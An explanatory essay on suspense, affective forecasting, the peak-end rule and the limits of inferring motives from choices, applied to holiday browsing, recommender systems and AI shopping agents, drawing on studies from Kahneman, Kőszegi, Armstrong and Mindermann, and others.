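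Learning everything at once is the worst of the three for either kind of spectator, because the starting odds fix how much there is to learn. With even odds, the squared changes in belief must add up to 0.25 on average. Taking the square root favours many moderate changes over a single large one, so a spectator who likes suspense wants the information spread evenly. Over n equal stages, total suspense is 0.5 × √n, so four stages give twice as much as one.

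A spectator who prefers surprise does better with the 75% lead, because it leaves more room for an upset. But upsets are surprising only if they are rare. If every film by a director ends with a twist, for example, the audience will expect one.

Television audiences provide some evidence for the model. Paolo Bizzozero, Raphael Flepp and Egon Franck (2016) used live betting odds to calculate suspense and surprise during Wimbledon matches, and found that both attracted viewers. Surprise seemed to matter more. But audience size measures engagement, so the study can't show how much viewers enjoyed themselves. The model also leaves out boredom and the value of viewers' time, so it would recommend a match that lasted for weeks.

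Suspense differs from savouring because a spectator can feel it without wanting either player to win. Someone browsing holiday listings might be just as gripped by whether a strange house on a cliff has a bathroom. If every listing were obviously perfect, they could savour all of them but would have nothing to find out.

Choosing can make people more curious about the outcome. Augustin, in *More Implications of Making Choices*, describes an experiment by Patricia Verdugo and colleagues in which participants were more curious about lotteries they had chosen than about ones the researchers had chosen for them, and more willing to wait for the result. This held even after the researchers accounted for which lottery participants had initially preferred. So an evening's browsing may be enjoyable for several reasons, and removing the choice could also make finding out less fun.

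### Letting an AI agent choose

An AI shopping agent that searches, compares and buys for someone can take away the choosing, the browsing and the suspense all at once. Whether this is a loss depends on the person and the purchase, and few people would miss comparing printer cartridges, for example.

Participants in Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues' study could also delegate to software, and most of their mistakes came from keeping control. They kept it on 47% of the rounds where delegating would have paid better, and delegated on only 5% of the rounds where it would have paid worse. But the software picked shapes in a guessing game, which saved people almost no effort, whereas an agent that books a holiday could save them several evenings.

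Someone who keeps control out of sensible caution about the result can look the same as someone who likes being in control. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Amine Allouah, Omar Besbes and colleagues (2025) let AI agents shop in a mock online store and found that the agents' purchases depended heavily on where a product appeared on the page, with different models favouring different positions. A shopper who knew this might keep control simply to get a better product. The experiment measured what the agents bought, so it doesn't show what a shopper might miss by not doing the shopping.

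Suppose an agent and its owner would pick equally good cottages. An owner who gains 2 units of value from the act of choosing should keep the job, and one who loses 2 units from it should hand it over, even if the agent's pick is slightly worse. An agent that learned only from past bookings would treat these two owners alike. It could instead ask which parts of the job they want to keep. Someone who enjoys looking but dislikes deciding could browse and let the agent choose and book, while someone who wants to make the final choice without searching could ask for a list of three.

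## When people misjudge what they will enjoy

Some people browse holidays because they want the trip itself, but are wrong about what it will be like. Psychologists call predicting one's own feelings affective forecasting. If someone books a cottage expecting to love it and then has a dull week, the booking shows their predicted utility but is weak evidence of how much they enjoyed the stay. To find such mistakes, researchers have to compare people's choices and predictions with what they later feel.

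### Choosing something other than happiness

A choice can disappoint people even when they correctly predicted how it would make them feel. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?*, Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Rees-Jones (2012) gave survey respondents pairs of hypothetical options. One pair was a job paying $80,000 with about 7.5 hours of sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 with about six. Respondents said which option they would choose and which would make them happier.

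The study compared what people said they would choose (decision utility) with what they predicted would make them happier (predicted utility). The two answers usually agreed. Some of the exceptions could be explained by other things people cared about, such as a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and their social status. For example, a grandparent may correctly predict being bored at a noisy resort and still book it for the grandchildren. The study didn't follow anyone to see how happy they became, so it cannot show whether the predictions were right.

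### How a taste will change

In *Predicting a changing taste*, Kahneman and Snell (1992) asked people to predict how their liking for things such as ice cream would change if they had them repeatedly for about a week. The participants then had them and rated them. Their predictions had almost no correlation with how their liking changed. Someone who knows they like pistachio ice cream today may have little idea whether they will like it more or less by the end of the week.

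Long experience doesn't remove these errors. In *Do We Know What We Enjoy?*, Villinger, Wahl and colleagues (2020) asked 73 people how happy eating makes them. The participants then used a smartphone to record how they felt as they ate over 14 days. Their forecasts differed significantly from the feelings they recorded, although everyone had already eaten thousands of meals.

### Asking a stranger instead

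If people forecast badly, they might do better to ask someone who has already had the experience. *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert and colleagues, 2009) tested this with 25 women before a five-minute speed date. According to TIME magazine, some women saw the man's photograph and a short profile, which included his hometown and favourite film. Others saw only another woman's rating, from 1 to 100, of how much she had enjoyed her date with him.

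The women who saw only the stranger's rating predicted their own enjoyment more accurately. The same thing happened in a second experiment, in which 88 students predicted their reaction to an evaluation by another student. But participants and independent judges both expected information about the event to be more useful. According to a grant report published by the National Science Foundation, reports from strangers were also as useful as reports from friends, although people expected friends' reports to be better.

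Surrogate prediction, or surrogation, means using another person's reaction to forecast one's own. Recommenders that learn from other people's ratings rely on the same idea. But the speed dates were a favourable test of it, because a photograph and a favourite film give little idea of what five minutes of conversation will be like, and the other woman was a student at the same university who had met the same man. A retired couple's review of a cottage may be less useful to someone travelling with a toddler. Each woman also predicted from only one kind of information, so the experiment doesn't show whether having both would have worked better.

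### Do people overestimate their reactions?

The best-known claim about affective forecasting is that people overestimate how much events will affect their feelings, which psychologists call the impact bias. One cause is that people concentrate on the most striking part of an event. *Using emotion to guide decisions* (2023) gives the example of someone who looks forward to watching the sun set over the beach without thinking about sunburn and wet, sandy clothes. People also underestimate how quickly they will get used to a change.

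Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argue in *Accuracy and Artifact* that the usual way of measuring this bias exaggerates it. In a typical study, people imagine that their candidate has won an election and predict how happy they will feel "in general" a few days later. After the election, the researchers ask how happy they feel in general, without mentioning the result. People may have taken the first question to mean how they would feel when thinking about the election, in which case the researchers are comparing answers to two different questions.

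Levine and colleagues tested this with 394 students before and after Barack Obama beat John McCain in 2008. Before the election, Obama's supporters gave almost the same average answer whether they were asked how happy they would feel in general (7.43 on a nine-point scale) or how happy they would feel about an Obama victory (7.50). After the election, the wording mattered much more. When asked about their happiness in general, both sides reported milder feelings than they had predicted. When asked about the result, McCain's supporters were about as unhappy as they had predicted, and Obama's were slightly happier than they had predicted.

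People's forecasts correlated at 0.89 with their feelings about the election result and at 0.30 with their feelings in general. The higher figure overstates how well people forecast, because it combines the two groups of supporters, and anyone could have predicted that Obama's supporters would be happier about his victory. It is much harder to predict which of two pleasant cottages someone will prefer.

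In a further study, Levine and colleagues asked students how they had understood the question about general happiness. At least three-quarters said they thought it was about the election. Another experiment added questions to distinguish general happiness from happiness about a particular event, and students then made less extreme predictions. The happiness they expected after a surprisingly good exam grade fell from 8.44 to 7.38.

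Wilson and Gilbert, two of the psychologists who had established the impact bias, disagreed with Levine and colleagues. In *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013), they accused them of leaving out studies that contradicted their conclusion and misclassifying others. For seven studies that asked about a specific event straight after it happened, Levine and colleagues had found no average overestimation. Wilson and Gilbert found an average overestimation of half a standard deviation, or 0.35 standard deviations without the most disputed studies.

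Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) responded with a new experiment in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*. People read a summary of an article about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading all of it. Their predictions averaged 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Other people read the whole article and rated how bad they felt immediately afterwards. Their ratings averaged 4.33, which was not significantly lower. A third group read the article and then watched a neutral video for two minutes before answering, and their ratings averaged only 2.93. People seem to have predicted their initial feeling fairly well, but the feeling faded very quickly.

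Both sides accept that people overestimate how much an event will change their overall happiness. They have not settled how well people predict what they will feel while they are paying attention to the event. Someone choosing between cottages for a week's stay mostly needs to predict those feelings, but a person who moves to the coast to become happier is relying on a prediction about overall happiness and has more reason to doubt it.

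### Forecasting an ordinary day

People may be better at predicting everyday feelings than their reactions to rare events such as elections and exam results. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (Moeck, Grewal and colleagues, 2026), 209 adults predicted each evening how they would feel the next day, then reported their feelings up to nine times during that day, on scales from 0 to 100. On average, they overestimated their positive feelings by 3 points and their negative feelings by 6.

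They could also tell better days from worse ones, though only roughly. When someone predicted a day 10 points more positive than their usual forecast, it turned out about 2.6 points more positive than their usual day. Forecasts for a whole week were less accurate and overestimated negative feelings by 16 points. In a second study, 69 people predicted their reaction to whatever they were least looking forward to that day. They expected to feel slightly worse than they did.

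The size of the error depended on when Moeck and colleagues asked about the experience. People's forecasts of the next day's negative feelings were 6 points higher than their reports during the day, but matched their ratings at the end of it. The researchers suggest that forecasts and later ratings agree because both draw on memory. They cite a study of holidays in which people's predictions and memories were both more emotional than their feelings at the time. A forecast can therefore match a later rating even if both are wrong about the experience.

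### Longer pain with a better ending

Remembered utility can differ from experienced utility even after only a few minutes. In the cold-water experiment described earlier, most of the men chose to repeat the longer trial. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) explain this choice in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* with what is now called the peak-end rule, which says that people judge an episode by roughly the average of how it felt at its worst moment and at its end.

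An earlier experiment shows how the rule works. People saw ratings of someone else's discomfort, made every five minutes on a scale from 0 to 10, and judged how bad the whole episode was. They thought the series 2, 5, 8 was much worse than 2, 5, 8, 4. The second series adds five more minutes of discomfort to the first, which raises the total from 15 to 19. But the average of its worst and last ratings is 6, compared with 8 for the first.

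The men in the cold-water experiment reported their discomfort throughout on a scale from 0 to 14. It was about 8.3 after 60 seconds of the longer trial and fell by 2.7 as the water warmed. Of the 21 men whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose to repeat the longer trial. The other 11, who felt little or no improvement, were almost evenly split. The rule predicts this, because for them the ending was about as bad as the worst moment.

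Most of the men knew which trial had lasted longer, but gave little weight to the difference. Nothing they said suggested that they were accepting more pain to have a better memory, which could have been a reasonable choice. Kahneman and colleagues also doubt that anyone would have kept their hand in the water if offered a dry towel after 60 seconds. They conclude that the choice was a mistake. In a replication without the continuous reports, 24 of 37 people made the same choice.

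Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) found a similar pattern in patients who rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy. The patients' later judgments of the total pain were closely related to their pain at the worst moment and during the last three minutes, but not to the length of the procedure, which ranged from 4 to 69 minutes.

That study couldn't show what would happen if doctors changed the ending. *Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier and colleagues, 2003) reported a randomised trial of this with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor briefly left the tip of the tube in place at the end, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. These patients rated their pain in the final moments at 1.7 out of 10, compared with 2.5 in the other group. They also rated the whole procedure as slightly less unpleasant, at 4.4 rather than 4.9, although it had lasted longer.

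The rule may apply less well to a holiday. According to research summarised in *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (2026), the worst and last moments matter less after three to seven weeks, when people rely more on what they know about that kind of event. When people judge an ordinary day, their average feeling predicts the judgment best and the ending hardly matters.

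### What a rating leaves out

A guest's rating of a cottage is evidence of remembered utility, which is how good the stay seems in hindsight, so the less enjoyable of two stays can get the higher rating. Suppose a guest's daily enjoyment over five days in one cottage is 7, 7, 7, 7 and 3, because the boiler breaks on the last day. In another cottage it is 4, 4, 4, 4 and 8, because the guest finds a wonderful beach on the last day. The first stay has more total enjoyment, 31 to 24. But if the guest judges each stay by the average of its best and last days, the first scores 5 and the second scores 8.

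A recommender trained on these ratings would send more people to the second cottage. If guests instead remembered their average enjoyment, the ratings would be 6.2 and 4.8, which would put the cottages in the right order. Ratings are still useful, since a stay that was miserable throughout will get a low score under either rule. However, a site can't assume that a difference in stars reflects a difference in enjoyment.

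### Film fans against recommenders

The speed-date experiment suggests that a site with millions of other people's ratings would gain little by asking someone what they expect to enjoy. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tested this on MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by a research group at the University of Minnesota. From March 2023 to May 2024, members were asked on the homepage whether they had seen a particular film and, if not, how they thought they would rate it. They made 26,020 forecasts, and the main analysis uses 551 of these, from 277 members who rated the film at least a day later.

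Chen and colleagues treat a rating as a sum of four parts:

y = q + μ + τ + ε

Here q is the film's general appeal, μ is how generous the member is with stars, τ is how well the film suits this member, and ε is chance, such as the member's mood that evening. A recommender can estimate q and μ well from many ratings, but can estimate τ only from tastes the member has already shown. The member may also know that the trailer bored them or that they love the director, but neither the member nor the recommender can predict ε.

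The researchers compared members' forecasts with the site's own predictions and with three recommenders they trained on up to 33 million ratings. The first, matrix factorisation, describes each member's tastes and each film's qualities as lists of numbers and measures how well they match. The second uses the member's ratings of similar films. The third combines all the predictions with other facts about the film and the member.

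| Source of the prediction | Correlation with later rating | Average error in stars | Pairs of films in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
| MovieLens | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.54 | 0.73 | 64% |
| Similar films | 0.56 | 0.73 | 67% |
| Combined recommender | 0.59 | 0.72 | 66% |

Members predicted their own ratings better than every recommender did. Adding their forecasts to the combined recommender reduced its squared error by 26%, so members knew something about their tastes that the site's data didn't contain. Their advantage was larger for films with few ratings.

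The last column shows how often each method correctly ordered two films that the same member later rated differently. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Members did clearly better than MovieLens, but their lead over the three trained recommenders could easily be due to chance, because only 77 members had rated suitable pairs. A site that only needs to rank films may do about as well with a good recommender as by asking its members.

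The test was also hard for MovieLens because most of the films came from the hundred it had ranked highest for the member. Its predictions were therefore all similar and unlikely to correlate strongly with anything. On 60 pairs from a broader selection of films, its correlation rose to 0.54, but the members' rose to 0.84.

A more serious concern is that the study could check a forecast only if the member later rated the film. Members rated 10.2% of the films they had expected to give five stars, but only 0.6% of those they had expected to give one. Chen and colleagues gave more weight to the kinds of forecast that seldom led to a rating, and members' forecasts were still more accurate than those of matrix factorisation, with a correlation of 0.75 against 0.53. But if people tend to switch off films that disappoint them and never rate them, the worst forecasts are missing from the data, and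 the weighting can't correct for that.

Members might also have made their forecasts come true by sticking to the number they first gave. To check this, the researchers looked at 238 films that members said they hadn't seen but had rated at least a month earlier, usually years before. A forecast can't influence a rating that already exists, and these forecasts still had a correlation of 0.67 with the old ratings. The recommenders did at least as well, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.73. They had plenty of data, because the films were mostly old and popular and the members had rated many others. Some members may also have faintly remembered liking the film.

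These results are consistent with the speed-date experiment. Film fans choosing a film know much more about what they are choosing than someone looking at a stranger's photograph. Other people's opinions were also less informative for films, since a film's average rating had a correlation of only 0.25 with the rating a member later gave it. But the MovieLens study measured success by ratings, which reflect how people remember a film. Someone who sees themselves as a lover of slow dramas may predict four stars for one and then give it four stars despite being bored throughout.

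### When to trust an expectation

A person's forecast of how they will feel during a specific experience is good evidence about the outcome when they know that kind of experience well. Such forecasts are most useful when few similar people have left ratings. The holiday browser's guess about which of three Cornish cottages they would like best therefore deserves some weight, especially if they have stayed in that part of Cornwall before.

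Travellers' forecasts are weaker evidence about how they will feel after the novelty wears off, or whether the trip will make them happier for months. For a first visit to an unfamiliar country, reports from similar travellers may be a better guide. The speed daters would probably have ignored such reports given the choice, so a site may need to display them prominently.

A person who expects to enjoy something isn't necessarily browsing for that reason. Showing them honest reviews could test this, much as telling lottery buyers the true odds would. If they believe the disappointing reviews and keep browsing just as happily, a forecasting error probably isn't why they browse.

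## What choices can and cannot reveal about motives

Showing someone honest reviews and watching what they do next is an experiment, but a recommender usually has only a record of what people chose while using it. People with different motives can leave identical records. Economists and computer scientists have worked out when this happens and what else a learner would need to know to tell the motives apart.

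### A discount rate with the wrong sign

In the earlier example of a delayed pleasure, someone who discounts later utility by 1% a day preferred to wait 5.5 days, which made the pleasure worth 1.31 times as much as having it now. An observer who ignores anticipation assumes that a delay of T days multiplies value by exp(−ρT), and solves for the discount rate ρ:

exp(−5.5ρ) = 1.31, so ρ = −ln(1.31) / 5.5 = −0.049

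The observer concludes that this person discounts at minus 4.9% a day instead of plus 1%.

To avoid this confusion, Loewenstein distinguishes discounting, a preference for earlier over later utility, from devaluing, the fall in what an outcome is worth today as its date moves further away. Choices between dates show devaluing, which equals discounting only if the wait itself is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. The table shows the rate an observer would infer from comparing each delay with having the pleasure now.

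| Delay | Value relative to now | Apparent discount rate per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.15 | −13.7% |
| 5.5 days | 1.31 | −4.9% |
| 30 days | 1.04 | −0.1% |
| 60 days | 0.77 | 0.4% |
| 1 year | 0.04 | 0.9% |

The true rate is 1% throughout. Loewenstein points out that savouring and dread lower such estimates, most of all at short delays. An observer who compared day 60 directly with day 365 would estimate the rate correctly, because by then savouring raises both values by the same proportion.

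A discount rate estimated from one kind of purchase may also be wrong for another. Loewenstein criticises a study that inferred people's discount rates from the air conditioners they bought. Cheaper models cost more to run, but the running costs arrive in small amounts inside a larger electricity bill, so buyers have little to dread and can look more impatient than they are. Someone who seems impatient about air conditioners and patient about holidays may have the same discount rate for both.

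### When anticipation leaves no trace

The observer with the wrong discount rate would still predict correctly that the person waits. *Utility from anticipation and personal equilibrium* (Kőszegi, 2009) examines how often choices can fail to reveal anticipation in this way. Its model has two periods. In the first, a person forms an expectation about the second. In the second, they choose, but can no longer change what they expected. Their utility can depend on both the expectation and the outcome, and the two can interact, as when a quiet night at home is worse for someone who expected a party.

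Planning becomes circular when people value anticipation, because what they choose may depend on what they expected, and what they can reasonably expect depends on what they will choose. Kőszegi's solution is a personal equilibrium, which is a plan that the person expects to follow and, given that expectation, wants to follow when the time comes. He assumes that people foresee their own behaviour correctly. He concedes that this assumption may be less reasonable than usual, since someone who enjoys anticipation would gain from being too optimistic.

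Anticipation can produce three kinds of behaviour that a person who cared only about outcomes would not show. One is a self-fulfilling expectation. Suppose that a person who expects to go away this weekend values going at 3 and staying home at 2, but if they expect to stay home, they value going at 0 and staying at 1. Both plans are personal equilibria, because the person prefers whichever option they expect to choose. An observer could see this person go one weekend and stay home the next, with the same options and a clear preference each time. In Kőszegi's example, a shopper who expected to buy shoes feels a loss on leaving without them, while one who didn't expect to buy them feels the price as a loss.

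Anticipation can also make people's choices inconsistent over time. Suppose a diner would rather expect a light meal and eat one (worth 2) than expect a rich meal and eat one (worth 1). But once they expect the light meal, they would enjoy surprising themselves with the rich one even more (worth 3). Because they know this, they can't expect to eat the light meal, so they expect the rich one, eat it, and get 1. Their tastes are the same before and during dinner, but, as in Caplin and Leahy's theory, anticipation no longer counts when they order.

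Finally, people may care about when they receive news, even if they can't use it. An employee who knows that a bonus will be either $10,000 or $20,000 may want to hear which at once, because they would hate being disappointed by the smaller sum more than they would enjoy being surprised by the larger. Partial news can be worse than none. In one of Kőszegi's examples, three outcomes are equally likely, and the risk of disappointment lowers the person's utility by 3 units if they learn nothing in advance. If they learn only whether the middle outcome will happen, the loss rises to 4 units on average, because two times out of three they still don't know whether they will get the best outcome or the worst.

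Kőszegi's main result, Theorem 3, is that if anticipation affects choices, it produces at least one of these three kinds of behaviour. The theorem covers a person who is time-consistent, doesn't care when unusable news arrives, and has no self-fulfilling expectations of the kind above. It also assumes that, whatever the person expected, there is no limit to how good an outcome could be for them. In every possible decision, this person chooses exactly like someone who has no anticipatory feelings and maximises the average value of some function v of outcomes alone.

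In the proof, time consistency ensures that the plan the person likes best beforehand is one they will carry out. The absence of self-fulfilling expectations ensures that any other plan they might carry out is equally good, so they always end up with a best plan. Because the person doesn't care when news arrives, a plan's value is the average value of its possible outcomes, each counted as if they had expected it for certain. The value v assigns to an outcome therefore includes the value of having expected it.

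The delayed pleasure shows what this hides. Suppose the person chooses once between today and day 5.5 and can't postpone again. Let x be the size of today's pleasure, y the size of the later one, and E[y] the amount of the later one they expect on average. With the numbers above, their utility is

x + 0.36 × E[y] + 0.95 × y

The person who savours the wait chooses exactly like someone with utility x + 1.31y, who gets nothing from waiting but enjoys the later pleasure, y, 31% more. You cannot distinguish these two people from one-off choices between the two dates. Their choices differ only if they can postpone again, because the person who savours the wait will want to, which is a form of time inconsistency.

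Kőszegi also gives an extreme case, in which one person gets utility only from the outcome and another only from expecting it. Suppose the first gets 10 units of utility from a week in a cottage and the second gets 10 from looking forward to it. A 50% chance of the cottage is worth 5 to each, and they make the same bookings, provided that the second still picks the better cottage on the day. If the trip is cancelled the night before they leave, the first gets nothing, while the second has already had the full benefit. If a friend takes them to the cottage as a surprise, the first gains 10 and the second gains nothing. Kőszegi remarks that models with identical predictions about behaviour may have "radically different welfare implications". Even if a booking site correctly predicted every booking these two people made, its predictions would not show which of them a cancellation would hurt.

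Real people often do show signs of valuing anticipation. They put off treats, and in the experiments described earlier they wanted early news they couldn't use. But these signs have other explanations. Ordinary temptation also causes time inconsistency, and Kőszegi notes that people who care only about outcomes may avoid information to control their own future behaviour. For example, a smoker who is trying to quit might prefer not to learn that one cigarette does little harm.

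An experimenter can measure how an expectation changes a later choice, for example by promising someone a cottage in 99% of cases and letting them choose between the cottage and a flat in the other 1%. The person then expects the cottage even when they get to choose. This doesn't show how good it is to expect the cottage, because someone with correct expectations who expects the cottage nearly always gets it. Kőszegi proposes offering the choices to a representative who knows the person's preferences. The representative can choose things the person can't knowingly choose for themselves, such as a surprise trip or a promised trip that never happens. This works in theory, but the representative must already know what the experimenter is trying to find out.

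### The same behaviour, opposite values

Kőszegi's people make no mistakes, whereas an observer of real people has to work out both what they want and how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't settle both. They describe a person as a reward function together with a "planner", which is a rule that turns what the person wants into what they do. Here are three explanations of someone who browses rentals every evening:

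- They love browsing and always do what is best for them.
- They hate browsing and always do what is worst for them.
- They care about nothing and browse out of fixed routine.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so more data can't help. Even then, all three explanations fit, and any reward function can be made to fit if the observer may choose the planner freely. The paper also says that, whatever the observer then does on the person's behalf, there is a reward function under which it falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

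When several explanations fit the same behaviour, scientists normally prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. An explanation has to reproduce the person's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. Each of the three explanations above adds very little to that shortest program. For example, the explanation that the person loves browsing needs only a rule that gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. All three are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be. Any sensible explanation also has a mirror image that reverses both the reward and the planner, which adds little more than two minus signs to the program, so an observer can't even use simplicity to tell whether the person likes browsing or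 hates it.

They argue, but do not prove, that the explanation most of us would accept is considerably longer than these. It would have to give the exact size of each bias and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short. Nobody has settled what counts as reasonable.

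Two theories of what someone wants can predict the same evenings of browsing and still lead to opposite recommendations about whether to send them more listings. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that two theories with identical predictions are equally useful for making predictions, so this sort of ambiguity would be harmless in physics.

Armstrong and Mindermann agree that nobody seriously thinks the holiday browser hates browsing and always does what is worst. People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and their judgments often match, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them, with enough data, would be sufficient to infer people's preferences. Common sense rules out the person who always does what is worst, but it doesn't settle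 which of the four readings of the holiday browser is right, because each combines a plausible view of what the person values with a plausible view of whether they are making a mistake.

### Modelling how people go wrong

One response is to build known mistakes into the model. The algorithm by Evans and colleagues, described earlier, also allows for false beliefs and a form of impatience called hyperbolic discounting, which divides the utility of something d steps away by 1 + kd. Suppose k is 1, a vegetarian café is worth 10 to someone, and a donut shop two steps before it is worth 6. Six steps before the shop, the donuts count for 6/7 ≈ 0.86 and the café for 10/9 ≈ 1.11, so the person sets out for the café. At the shop door, the donuts count for 6 and the café for 10/3 ≈ 3.33, so they go in. Someone who foresees this may take a longer route to avoid passing the shop.

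Evans and colleagues gave the algorithm three walks through a small map, two ending at a donut shop and one at a café. A model without time inconsistency infers that the walker prefers donuts and treats the café visit as noise. Their model gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker prefers the café. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54% also thought the walker preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. Neither result is decisive, which seems reasonable given only three walks. The comparison treats human judgment as the standard, so it relies on the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

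The algorithm can infer only the mistakes and motives its designers included, and they didn't include savouring. If someone kept saving a pleasure for later, the algorithm would have to explain it as a false belief, a liking for the later option or a lot of noise in their choices.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and tried to infer their rewards from their behaviour. Treating a biased person as rational apart from random noise could give worse results than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the initial guess. Getting the type of bias right helped even when its assumed strength was slightly wrong.

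Most of the biases could make behaviour more informative to an observer who models them correctly. In one example, a far-sighted driver merges the same way whether or not they care about speed, so an observer can't infer that preference from the merge. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake if they care about speed and otherwise stays in lane, so the observer can tell. Chan and colleagues used simulations because nobody can directly observe real people's rewards. For the same reason, an experimenter who is wrong about people's biases might never discover the error. Their encouraging result therefore depends on knowledge of people's biases that a rental site doesn't have.

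Another response is to learn the biases from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) presents two ways to do this, and Armstrong and Mindermann call an early version of the work a promising first try. One way is to represent the planner with a flexible model that starts close to noisy rationality and is adjusted to fit what the person does. The other is to train the planner on examples. Both still need an assumption from outside the behaviour, either that people are roughly rational or that someone already knows the rewards in the examples. For the holiday browser, starting from rationality would favour interpretations in which the evenings are worth having, which may be wrong.

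### Inferring a state of mind

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, recommend that designers treat behaviour as indirect evidence of a mental state. They compare a click to a sonar echo: a submarine's crew can convert an echo's delay into a distance only because physicists know how sound travels through water, and designers likewise need psychology to convert clicks into preferences. Their example is a "smart pantry" that restocks whatever its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos and used to buy only small bags, but the pantry orders larger and larger ones because the owner finishes them. Better predictions of what the owner will eat would not solve this. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), in *Human bias in algorithm design*, also argue that designers need psychology to make algorithms that improve people's lives.

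Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing behaviours that take different amounts of thought. Clicking on an article is more automatic than reading to the end or writing a comment. If some content gets many clicks but few of the more deliberate responses, its clicks are poor evidence of what people want. They also suggest asking a small sample of users how satisfied they are, learning how their answers relate to their behaviour, and applying the result to similar people. Even an incomplete correction can help. Engineers improved search engines by allowing for people's tendency to click on results near the top of the page even when better ones are lower down.

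Comparing automatic and deliberate behaviour works best for urges. It would be less useful for distinguishing someone who savours trips from someone who likes browsing for its own sake, because both might carefully save dozens of listings. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that less automatic behaviour can also be biased, and that estimating what a person would do with no automatic impulse requires a mathematical model that psychology mostly lacks.

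It also matters why a person values something. De Font-Reaulx (2025) objects in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that a utility function can show that someone values a flu jab, but not that they value it as a way to avoid flu. A learner that attached the reward to the jab itself would have no basis for deciding what to do if better protection became available. De Font-Reaulx proposes calculating an event's value as its value in itself plus the value of the difference it makes to other things.

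Suppose an evening of browsing raises the holiday browser's chance of a good trip from 10% to 12%, and the trip is worth 50. Browsing is then worth 50 × 0.02 = 1 as a means to the trip. If the person also gets 2 from enjoying the browsing itself, the evening is worth 3. A utility function records only the total. To separate the two parts, someone has to change the situation, for example by making the trip impossible, which would leave the evening worth 2.

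### Telling the four readings apart

A general rule such as "nobody enjoys an hour of scrolling" would protect some people from a mistake but override the tastes of others. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, describe this as a central difficulty for behavioural economics, because people make mistakes and also want different things. Testing people individually avoids some of this difficulty. The tests below follow from the theories and experiments described so far, and the results given for them are predictions.

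If the person is savouring a trip, they should benefit from knowing about it in advance. Suppose a friend books them a cottage three months ahead and arranges the time off work. The friend can tell them immediately or the night before. The week away is the same either way, but a person who savours it loses three months of pleasure if the news comes late. The friend is acting as Kőszegi's representative, since nobody can plan their own surprise. The person makes no choice that would reveal the benefit, so the friend would need to ask how they feel during those months.

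A rental site could more easily vary the delay by offering the same cottage at the same price next week or in two months. People who savour anticipation should often take the later date, and some will want to postpone again when it arrives. But people with school-age children or no money this month may also choose to wait. A fairer test would include something with little to look forward to, such as a night in an airport hotel. Someone who delays the cottage but not the hotel is more likely to be savouring the anticipation.

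When a person wants to hear news can also hint at their motives. Suppose the host has already decided on the person's request, and the person can hear the answer now or just before departure. Their plans will be the same either way. If they want early news more when the wait is longer, this fits the savouring experiments. If they are just as keen to know whether a stranger got the cottage, they probably like finding out for its own sake. Indifference to the timing proves little, because by Kőszegi's theorem a person can savour a great deal without caring when the news comes.

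The easiest way to detect whether someone likes the browsing itself is to remove the chance to book. The site could show an archive of houses clearly labeled as no longer for rent. Someone who enjoys comparing kitchens should keep browsing and enjoy it about as much, while someone who is shopping for a real trip or looking forward to one should lose interest. The test needs to run for several weeks, because an urge or a habit could keep the person scrolling for a while, and some people can happily imagine a stay they know they will never have.

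To detect wanting without liking, the site could switch price alerts on and off in randomly chosen weeks and ask the person how they feel at random moments, both while browsing and at other times. If the person browses more in weeks with alerts, feels no better while browsing than at other times, and doesn't miss browsing in weeks without alerts, the alerts are creating an urge rather than reminding them of a pleasure. The person's reports are needed because browsing records alone would show only that alerts increase browsing.

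One way to test whether a person misjudges how much they will enjoy a trip is to have them forecast their enjoyment of each day, report how they feel several times a day while away, and make another forecast before their next holiday. Forecasts that are always too high, and don't come down with experience, would support the misjudgment reading. A rating given after the holiday is a poor substitute because it measures remembered utility. The test is slow for someone who books once a year, so a site might have to combine results from many similar travellers. A person could also savour a trip for months and then be disappointed by it, in which case both readings are right.

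A site that runs some of these tests can combine the results by multiplying probabilities, as Evans and colleagues' algorithm does. The table starts with the four readings equally likely and uses invented probabilities for two observations.

| | Savouring | Wanting without liking | Liking the browsing | Misjudging the trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Chance of browsing on when booking is impossible | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
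| Probability after seeing this | 11% | 33% | 50% | 6% |
| Chance of a lower mood while browsing | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Probability after seeing both | 4% | 75% | 16% | 5% |

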